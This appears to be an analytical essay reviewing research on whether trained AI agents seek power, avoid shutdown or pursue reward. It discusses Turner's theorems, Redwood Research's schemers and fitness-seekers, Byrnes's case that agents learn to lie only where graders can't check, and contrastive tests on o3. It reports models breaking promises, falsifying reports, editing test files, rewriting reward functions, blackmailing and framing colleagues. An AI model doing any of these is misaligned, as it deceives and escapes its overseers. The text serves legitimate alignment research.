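In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that is shut down receives the shutdown state's reward forever, as it would in any other state where it can stay. The agent then has no special reason to avoid shutdown, and the argument depends entirely on the number of alternatives. With only one alternative, shutdown is optimal for half of reward functions.

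The swap argument fails when rewards are negative. If shutdown gives −0.1 and the room gives −0.5 per step, staying in the room totals −5, so the robot prefers shutdown. After the swap, staying totals −1 and shutdown gives −0.5, so it still prefers shutdown. When running gives negative reward on average, most goals favour stopping. Whether the proof applies to an agent therefore depends on whether its goal gives each further step positive or negative reward. An agent that learned to finish errands quickly because each step gave it negative reward may prefer to stop.

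The discount factor determines how many states count in the argument. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room where the robot can stay counts if it is at most 22 steps away, but with 0.5 it counts only if the robot can reach it on the next step. Engineers choose the discount factor for the training reward, but a learned goal may have a different one, which nobody can look up.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. This holds in CoinRun, where a level with the coin in the wrong place never turns into a training level, but not for an office robot that can drive home. The swap still works for new rooms where the robot could settle, but swapping the reward of a familiar room might change what was best in training and so remove the goal from the set. If the robot can settle only in familiar places, n is 0 and the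 proof gives no guarantee. We may not need a random draw in that case, though. If the robot's learned goal really is binned rubbish, going back to work is worth about 1.6, more than any shutdown reward between 0 and 1.

The swap can also fail if the robot could have reached the new rooms during training but never did. A high reward in one of them would have given the robot a reason to leave its usual route, so a goal with such a reward doesn't fit how it behaved in training. The proof therefore applies better to an agent that people move somewhere new than to one that could have gone there on its own.

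### The maze agent

The other premises are that the agent learns a goal at all and that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that his theorems suggest an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. He later objected to Krakovna and Kramar's premises, citing an experiment with a mouse in a maze.

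Turner and his collaborators studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares in the top right-hand corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Its choice depended on how many steps away the cheese was and how close the cheese was to the corner. Turner had predicted roughly this, reasoning that training would strengthen whatever had usually come along with reward.

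This behaviour would be extremely unlikely if the goal were drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Suppose a new maze has 400 open squares, 25 of them in the corner, and the goal is equally likely to rank any of the 400 highest. The mouse would head for the corner in one maze out of 16, and in ten new mazes in a row about once in a trillion times. A uniform draw makes the goal in one new maze unrelated to the goal in the next, whereas the real mouse kept its habits from maze to maze.

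Defenders of the proof accepted that they couldn't predict from the set of goals where the mouse would go. They replied that one can still predict a tendency to seek power, because most of the goals in the set, including the kind of motive Turner had in mind, share it. Turner granted that the conclusion follows from the premises. In Shah's terms, he thought the result was predictive but not probable, though he still gave power-seeking a reasonably large chance for other reasons.

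I think Turner is right about the even draw, and the reply doesn't fully answer him. If training favours certain kinds of goal, the share of likely goals that avoid shutdown could be much higher or lower than the share of all goals that do. In the maze, for example, reaching the cheese ends the game, so a mouse that wants cheese heads straight for that ending, no matter how many other goals would keep it wandering.

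The experiment also bears on whether the mouse has a goal at all. Turner doubted that the network represents a reward function and optimises it. He and his collaborators suspected that it has several smaller motives whose influence changes with the mouse's position. Defenders replied that the proof requires only behaviour that is optimal for some reward function, whether or not the network represents that function. For example, the mouse might receive a small reward at each step for being near the corner and a fixed reward for being on the cheese, discount later rewards, and not know that the cheese ends the game. Turner's group doubted that such a model would match the mouse's choices in detail. The defenders' reply also makes the premise too easy to satisfy, since even the twitching robot meets it.

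### Whether counting goals tells us anything

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the ways its values could be rearranged. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. They will help her, even though 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those values to the four actions rank a crime highest. We would not conclude that this person is lucky not to be a criminal, because they act on the values they have, and their upbringing made some of the other arrangements very unlikely.

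This objection applies less to Krakovna and Kramar's version, which reshuffles only the rewards of states that training never reached. But people don't acquire random values when they move to a new city, and the mouse didn't acquire them in a new maze. Whether the argument applies to a learned goal depends on how far training on familiar cases constrains that goal in unfamiliar ones, and we can't determine that by counting reward functions.

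Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has eight states where the agent can stay, and the rest of the world has two. If each of these ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, a far-sighted agent will enter Dreamland for 80% of goals. If this argument is right, adding Dreamland is an easy way to reduce the danger. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the eight states are much the same and treat them as one. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it means that we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states.

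A defender of the argument from power-seeking could count only the differences that matter to the agent. That repairs the argument but removes its main appeal, which was that it required no knowledge of the agent's goal.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from cases like the keys and chests. He argues that broader training leaves fewer ways for a goal to go wrong, and reports that the language model GPT-4o readily explained why it would be a mistake to hoard keys. His point about breadth is plausible, because each additional situation in training rules out some goals and so shrinks the training-compatible set. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence because, as Turner argues in his thesis, an AI may know what people want without being motivated to do it. Thorstad himself observes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

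Thorstad's strongest point is that the theorems leave out the step from avoiding shutdown to taking control from people, which goes much further. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent may likewise value staying on and still refuse to harm anyone to do so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents.

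### What power-seeking predicts when the goal is unknown

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to find what is true in the argument without assuming that rewards add up over time. He models an agent that maximises the expected value of a final outcome. Because the agent's goal is unknown, he draws the values of the outcomes at random, under three conditions: the draw doesn't favour any outcome over another, it doesn't rule out any set of values, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

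An option gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of probabilities over outcomes available. Tarsney proves that if one option allows everything a second allows and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival often fits the first case, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been switched off. That reasoning assumes that the agent loses nothing by staying on, which is false when staying on brings negative rewards.

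Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

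| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the best chance of the one good outcome, so which option gives more power depends on the agent. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about how the agent got its goal, which for a trained agent means knowing something about its training.

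The prediction is firmer for an agent that could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with that power than without it, so the incomparable cases matter less. The agent may still decline if it expects to do very well anyway or if the attempt would have serious drawbacks. Tarsney thinks if future agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, we may be able to predict relatively little about what they will do from the convergence of their instrumental goals. So the argument deserves more weight for a system that could plausibly overpower everyone who might stop it than for the office robot, whose supervisor can unplug it.

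Tarsney leaves open how an aversion to seeking power would change these results. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's motives has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. But developers can try to train an aversion into a particular agent, and evidence that they succeeded would count for more than any figure for the share of random goals that favour seeking power.

He also separates having power from taking it away from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any toppings another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An agent that stays on while nobody minds takes no power from anyone, but once a supervisor tries to turn it off, only one of them can get the outcome they want.

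## Predicting whether training favours reward-seeking or local heuristics

Suppose a policy network scores highly after training, and nobody can tell from its parameters what goal, if any, it learned. It may aim at reward, or at something that usually comes with reward. It may also have no overall aim, only a separate habit for each kind of task. The scores don't distinguish these cases, but the way it was trained makes some of them more likely than others.

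### The argument from selection

Training strengthens whatever raises the score. An agent that understands how its grader works and wants a high score will score well on every task, including those the grader marks wrongly. According to the argument from selection, long enough training should therefore produce an agent that wants reward.

Turner replied in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selection favours everything that correlates with reward. If the office robot earns reward only by binning rubbish, training equally favours robots that want clean floors, full bins or reward. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people want food, company and sex more than descendants.

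Critics answered that reward never matches the intended task perfectly. Suppose the supervisor also presses the reward button when the robot fills the bin with clean paper. A robot that wants clean floors then earns less than one that wants reward. This is a good objection to the hope that training will select the intended motive. But a robot with a habit of binning any paper it sees also earns the extra reward, so grading mistakes don't by themselves favour reward-seeking over a habit fitted to those mistakes.

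Another objection, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that plans. Evolution cannot plan, but it produced people who plan to win at Go. Similarly, a network trained by REINFORCE might learn a procedure that models each new task and searches for the actions with the highest reward. The objection does not include an estimate of how often training will produce such a network.

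### Motives that score equally well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model to compare the candidates. It uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from a motive's actions to their consequences. In simplified form, the graph is a chain:

rewarded action → high score → training strengthens the motive → the motive shapes behaviour in deployment → long-term power or other results.

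A motive is "fit" if its actions during training cause it to influence the model's behaviour in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that can all be as fit as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want something in the middle of the chain, such as a high score or influence in deployment. Reward-seekers belong to this family.
- Schemers want something at the end of the chain, such as long-term power, and score well in order to get it.
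- Bundles of heuristics, which Redwood Research calls kludges, contain many separate drives towards things at the start of the chain.

Suppose a coding model faces a test that only a wrong answer can pass. A reward-seeker returns the wrong answer because it will score well. A schemer returns it because a low score might lead training to change its goals. A model with heuristics returns it because it has learned to copy the expected value whenever a test looks odd. All three receive the same update. In deployment, the reward-seeker may look for whoever could be grading it, the schemer may look for a safe chance to gain power, and the model with heuristics will keep copying expected values.

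Score doesn't distinguish the three, so predictions have to rest on other properties of the motives. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced on every task, which may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over heuristics. But a schemer also has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal. Redwood Research argues that this extra reasoning never improves the score, so it may fade during training and leave a fitness-seeker.

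The argument from fading is weak. Byrnes points out that language models retain the name of a street in a small Minnesota town through billions of training examples where it is no use. One could reply that an unused fact does not hurt performance, whereas a schemer that works out its strategy afresh on every task wastes capacity that training could use. Byrnes answers that the strategy can become a habit, which the model reconsiders only when an opportunity appears, much as people keep secret wishes for years.

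Fitness-seekers also include models that want something other than reward. One kind of fitness-seeker wants reward only for its current episode (the set of actions that share one reward). If it writes a program and then receives a separate reward for reporting faults in it, it has no reason to hide the faults when it writes the report. An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping what the model does in deployment, and would give up reward if taking it might lead developers to retrain the model. Training could produce either for much the same reasons, so an estimate that covers only the desire for reward is too narrow.

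Mallen says the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which he thinks might be the main cause of its final motives.

### Why the starting point matters

When two motives earn equal reward, the one that was commoner at the start tends to win. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) derives this from the policy-gradient update. The average push on each option's parameter is

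probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model fails at a task 70% of the time, for a reward of 0. It succeeds out of a wish to help 20% of the time and out of a wish for reward 10% of the time, earning 1 in both cases. The average reward is 0.3, so each success earns 0.7 more than average. The average update therefore pushes towards the wish to help by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and towards the wish for reward by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The more common motive gets twice the push because it occurs twice as often. If training follows the average update, then by the time the model fails on only 1% of attempts, it acts from the wish to help about 92% of the time and from the wish for reward about 7%. The ratio has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, even though both motives earn the same reward.

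Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so a rare motive can also come to dominate through luck in the first few steps. Geodesic found more variation between simulated runs when batches were small and the learning rate was high.

A more common behaviour eventually loses its lead if a rarer one earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve only 80% of tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the model starts with 30% honest attempts, 5% cheating and 65% failures, the push is about 0.15 towards honest work and 0.04 towards cheating. Once honest attempts reach 95% and failures have disappeared, the average reward is 0.81. Training then pushes slightly away from honest work and towards cheating, so cheating takes over if training continues long enough.

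*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can select between policies a language model already has. The researchers built a model that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, and trained it with reinforcement learning on one set of questions. Accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on a second set containing the same underlying questions. In one run, the probability of answering as Bob went to 1 and that of Alice to 0, so training had selected a character rather than removed the model's ability to answer. Because the researchers planted both characters, the experiment does not show that ordinary models contain rival motives of this kind.

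### A toy model of how reward-seeking emerges

Geodesic's model has a single task. *Physics of RL* (2026) asks what happens when a model trains on many tasks, which it calls environments. It sorts each attempt into one of two kinds, depending on whether the model reasons about how to get reward. Three numbers describe an environment:

- p, the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking;
- the reward-seeking skill, which is the average reward of those attempts;
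- the local skill, which is the average reward of all other attempts, where the model relies on habits that work in that environment.

Take p = 0.01, a reward-seeking skill of 0.6 and a local skill of 0.3. The expected reward is

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303.

A reward-seeking attempt earns 0.297 more than average, and any other attempt earns 0.003 less. By the formula above, the push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.297 ≈ 0.003, which is positive but small because the model rarely makes such attempts.

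Training also improves each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it. Each skill s is the logistic function of a parameter, so the gradient on that parameter is the share of attempts that use the skill multiplied by s(1 − s). For the local skill this is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21, about 70 times the gradient towards reward-seeking. If all the parameters learn at the same speed, the local skill reaches 0.6 when p has risen only from 1% to about 1.01%. After that, the local heuristics earn more than reward-seeking and training lowers p, so training in one environment favours the heuristics.

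Training in a single environment can still favour reward-seeking if reward-seeking starts out more skilled and the local heuristics improve slowly, or if it starts without an advantage but improves fast enough to overtake them.

Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking if the tendency to think about reward carries over from one to another. Suppose it carries over fully and neither skill carries over at all. With N such environments, the push on p is N times as strong, while each local skill improves no faster. In the example, training then starts to favour reward-seeking at roughly 120 environments, or about 1,200 if p starts at 0.001. If the local skills carried over just as well, adding environments would speed everything up equally and training would still favour the heuristics.

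*Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity. It falls on roughly a straight line when plotted against the starting probability on a log-log plot. The line also appeared in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed from one another, with transfer weakening as the distance between them grew. These simulations assumed that reward-seeking has a higher skill on average than local skills and transfers at least as well.

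The model makes several other assumptions:

- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and a single number describes the tendency.
- Both routes can eventually earn the full reward.
- Getting better at one route doesn't help with the other.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- All environments train at the same time, so there is no progression from easy tasks to hard ones.

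The third assumption is especially doubtful, because a coding model that thinks about its grader still has to write code. *Physics of RL* notes that if local skill helped reward-seeking but reward-seeking didn't help local skill, reward-seeking would emerge more easily. A commenter pointed out that the paper's model leaves out the extra step of thinking about the grader. If reward-seeking only adds that step to the local skill, training may do better to improve the skill and skip the step. Arithmetic, like thinking about reward, is useful across many tasks, so showing that training favours general skills doesn't show that it favours thoughts about reward.

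No experiment has yet confirmed the critical number. *Physics of RL* proposes training language models with a known skill gap, first on single environments and then on several, and measuring how far each quantity transfers. Until someone does this, the theoretical model is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

### What Turner has revised

Turner's 2022 argument implied that p starts near zero, because updates strengthen only computations the network already performs, and early in training none of these represent reward.

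He has since withdrawn this argument as it applies to language models, which learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader will want this" can therefore occur in the first graded attempt, and training can strengthen it.

Turner gives two more reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Models are trained on many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and may imitate them. He also thinks someone could easily and deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, for instance by telling it to. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize* cites experimental support for the first reason. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while documents about well-behaved AI reduced it.

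Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He cites as evidence that the models in the study by Denison and colleagues rarely rewrote their reward function. He would count himself wrong if, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, a trained system chose a higher reward signal over completing the task, and if it also tried to influence the signal itself. This would count only if neither instructions to maximise reward nor training on examples of it had caused the behaviour.

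This standard is much stricter than the one in *Physics of RL*, which counts a model as a reward-seeker if it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. A model could do that on every task and still complete each one honestly. Turner could therefore be right about reward maximisers even if diverse training produces reward-seeking.

### Rewards based on behaviour alone

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Almost every reward in the literature is behaviorist in this sense, including the scores of reward models, which depend only on the text a language model produces. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such a reward cannot distinguish an agent that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught.

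Suppose an agent reports on failed experiments. An honest report earns a reward of 0, an undetected lie 1 and a detected lie −5. For nine in ten of these experiments, the grader can detect a lie.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 |
| Lie only where the grader can't check | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The last policy does best if the agent can tell which lies the grader will detect. Byrnes expects agents to learn this because they sometimes break rules and see what follows. To the objection that "never lie" is simpler, he replies that MuZero's value function can learn to avoid Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.

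He also doesn't think that developers can solve the problem by planting fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing the agent for taking them. A prisoner who has failed to escape several times will still leave if a riot opens the gates, because he has learned which attempts fail but still wants to get out. This example assumes that the prisoner already wants to leave, so it doesn't show that training would create such a wish.

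Byrnes reached his conclusion by writing out a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist makes some points that still matter for an estimate:

- As in Byrnes's 2021 essay, an agent tends to want what came just before its reward. If nothing visible happens then, it has no obvious object, such as a button, to become attached to.
- An agent may care about how people would judge its work today, without caring about a judgement it has forced out of them. The two agree until the agent interferes with the judges.
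- An agent that likes its present motives may avoid experiences that would change them, as people avoid trying addictive drugs.

The pessimist wins the argument, mainly because small deceptions succeed and gradually grow into large ones. But the two agree that the agent need not think about graders at all. It may simply dislike cheating in ways that other people can see, a heuristic that Byrnes thinks would still lead to scheming. His argument therefore supports the prediction that training will fail to instil honesty more strongly than the prediction that it will produce explicit reward-seeking.

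He applies the argument mainly to future systems that learn as the brain does, and to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Language models get most of their abilities from imitating text, and training on human ratings changes them relatively little. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which could gradually dilute the good behaviour learned from text.

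### Features of a training run

| Feature | Effect on the estimate of reward-seeking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied environments with a similar grading process | Raises it | Thoughts about the grader can transfer where local habits don't |
| A few environments, repeated many times | Lowers it | Local habits have time to catch up |
| Pretraining on text about AI and reward | Raises it | The thought is available from the start |
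| Earlier training that makes another motive common | Lowers it, if that motive earns as much | The commoner motive gets larger updates |
| Grading mistakes that differ from task to task | Raises it | Working out what the grader wants pays more than any one habit |
| One grading mistake that recurs | Little change | A habit can exploit it |
| A penalty for long reasoning | Lowers it | Thinking about the grader costs words |
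| Telling the model during training that exploits are allowed | Lowers it | A model that follows instructions can then score as well as a reward-seeker |
| Further training against any reward-seeking that developers notice | Uncertain | It may remove the motive, or select influence-seekers and schemers that are harder to detect |

The office robot trained by policy gradient is at the low end for reward-seeking. It learns one job, starts without a concept of reward and can earn nearly all the available reward through habits. A language model trained on thousands of graded tasks is much nearer the high end, though nobody has measured its starting probability or how well its habits transfer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. OpenAI found that one model became more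 sensitive to its grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. This fits the toy model's prediction but doesn't show that the variety of tasks was the cause.

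## Testing a trained model for reward-seeking

Training scores can't show whether a language model does what its users want or what it expects its grader to reward, because the two are usually the same. A test for reward-seeking needs a case where the model expects the grader to reward something that its users or developers don't want.

The simplest way to create such a conflict is to describe it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked models for an odd number, with a note that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy saved late in training) followed the note instead of the user. But capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. One sided with the users and explained that graders would reward this. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and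 sided with OpenAI's leadership. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass the test by guessing what the testers hope to see.

### What a model's stated reasons show

Suppose a coding model writes "to get a higher reward, I should handle empty lists" in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers. Turner lists four readings of a sentence like this. They lead to different forecasts of what the model would do if the grader stopped checking empty lists:

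- "Reward" may be loose talk for doing the job well. The model would go on handling empty lists.
- The model may be repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AIs often reason about reward. The sentence then tells us little about what the model will do.
- The model may want reward as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its goals. It would stop bothering with empty lists as long as pleasing the grader still served that purpose.
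- The model may want reward for its own sake, and would also stop.

A model's stated reasons can also be excuses. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and being honest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests reworded as maths problems. Afterwards it gave harmful answers about as often as a version that had gone through the same reinforcement learning without first being trained on the constitution. But it argued that its rules didn't cover the request before 92% of those answers, compared with 34% for the other version. Since the two versions behaved alike despite this difference, the justifications are a poor guide to what caused the behaviour.

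A model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, and its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a mention of the grader in the model's written reasoning, because the researchers intervened and observed the effect, but it requires access to the model's internals.

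### The contrastive test

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a method that also uses an intervention, this time on the model's beliefs. They ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about its grader.

1. They pick a harmless choice that comes up constantly in programming. One is whether to build a list in Python with a one-line expression, called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop. (The others are single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or simply stops.)
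2. They pick two parties whose wishes could guide the model, such as the grader and the users.
3. They write a description of a fictional world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A language model expands it into memos, articles, training manuals and other documents, about 4,600 for each party.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
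5. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anybody's preferences, and count how often each copy uses a comprehension. The gap is the first copy's rate minus the second's.

The possible results for three idealised models show how to interpret the gap:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are reversed | Gap |
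|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Always follows the users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both and has a habit of its own | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The documents describe only what each party prefers. If they described AI models adopting a style, the copies might just imitate those models, and the gap would not tell us anything about why the copies adopted it.

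The test includes an opposing party because a first version without one failed. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. A model that serves its users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. It can't make that inference if the documents also say that users want the opposite.

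Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing features that start from different rates. A rise from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by more than five, while a rise from 50% to 58%, also 8 points, multiplies them by about 1.4. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use the difference in log-odds:

gap = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two copies' rates.

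### Trying the test on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues built three models with known motives before using the test on a model whose motives were unknown. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To do this, they instructed the model to serve one party and collected cases in which it chose what that party wanted. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing the party as its own aim, and trained on the result.

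On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three versions. For instance, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users. The results were also mostly right across four kinds of coding task, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four.

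Højmark and colleagues blame that version, not the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the users' version had learned its new aim least well, though its gaps did move towards users compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap hard to interpret, because a model trained to serve users can still come out slightly on the grader's side. Comparing the same model before and after some training is more reliable, since any bias in the documents is the same in both measurements.

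### Results for o3 and for two reward hackers

The main experiment used a training run of o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues took four checkpoints from it and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairings of four parties and two directions. The fourth party was a fictional European law, which they expected to matter least. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so training had not just made the model more responsive to documents about authority in general. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others, including ordinary programming exercises.

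They then replaced the harmless choice with one between honesty and finishing the task. An agent has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
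|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In a second situation, where the model had to falsify a report to regulators to succeed, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint broke its promise after reasoning that the leadership condemned broken commitments but that the unit tests would fail if it kept the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for its clarity, so the rates are better evidence than the transcript.

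Before reading any documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often than either of its copies did afterwards. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents, which discuss honesty at length, made both copies more honest. So 40% doesn't describe how the early checkpoint behaved in training, and only the difference between the copies is informative. For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to the original rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. One would expect this of a model that already assumed the grader rewarded finishing.

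Redwood Research supplied two further models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues used short Python tasks to compare each model with its version from before this training. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer. Redwood's staff had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

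The documents never mentioned editing test files, which has nothing to do with list comprehensions. A model that had learned only to edit tests would not be expected to change its programming style to suit a grader. The result therefore suggests that this training strengthened a general tendency to satisfy the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much smaller, and on the promise-breaking task it was unclear or reversed.

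### Where the test can mislead

The test does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, for example to avoid retraining. Both change their behaviour when they learn that the grader would approve of something else. Their behaviour would differ if the grader had no power over their other goals, but the test doesn't create that situation.

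The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one family of models, without the safety training that released models receive. Most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the rise, such as that later checkpoints absorb documents better, or recall more because they reason for longer, and found that none accounted for it. Random variation between fine-tuning runs also seems too small to explain it. Five repeats of one setting gave final rates within 4 points of one another, although the repeats shared most of their documents and so probably understate the variation.

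A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not care about the grader or may have failed to recall during the task what it had learned. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some environments, and they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked.

A model may also state a belief that has little effect on its behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful service to developers. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. Yet when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, its behaviour in other areas worsened more than that of models that had not been trained on the documents. In a separate experiment, documents that linked cheating with a particular style of moral reasoning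 did shape what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can overturn old ones. If so, the contrastive test is more reliable for quotation marks, where the model has few prior beliefs about graders, than for honesty. A large gap is still evidence, since a belief that had no effect on the model could not have produced it.

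### Tampering and wider misconduct

The contrastive test shows whether a model tries to satisfy its grader, but not whether it would rewrite the grader if it could. In Denison et al. (2024), models rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of cases. Turner puts the count at 8 in 33,000 trials, about 0.02%, though a broader definition of tampering might give a higher number.

Redwood's two models did tamper, by editing test files, but their training had rewarded this. The two findings are compatible, since models seldom moved on to tampering from lesser forms of gaming but readily learned it when training rewarded it. A low rate of tampering in a model that was never rewarded for it is therefore weak evidence that a model that was rewarded for it will rarely tamper.

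Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour that no grader rewards. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit flawed programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect independently. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then tested whether the models would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand their own role, and had an automated auditor probe them for other misconduct. Misconduct rose at about the point in training where cheating began, and did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

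The increase largely disappeared when the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models cheated just as much and received the same reward, but they scored about as well on the misconduct measures as models that had never cheated. So what a model learns from a reward seems to depend on what it takes the rewarded act to mean, which the reward function alone doesn't determine. The finding rests on one model, one set of tasks and four or five runs per condition, and Jose and Stastny mention another team that measured no benefit from inoculation in its models.

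A grader doesn't reward a model for framing a colleague, so this misconduct isn't reward-seeking. A developer who finds that a model cheats on tests has to check for both reward-seeking and misconduct that doesn't seek reward.

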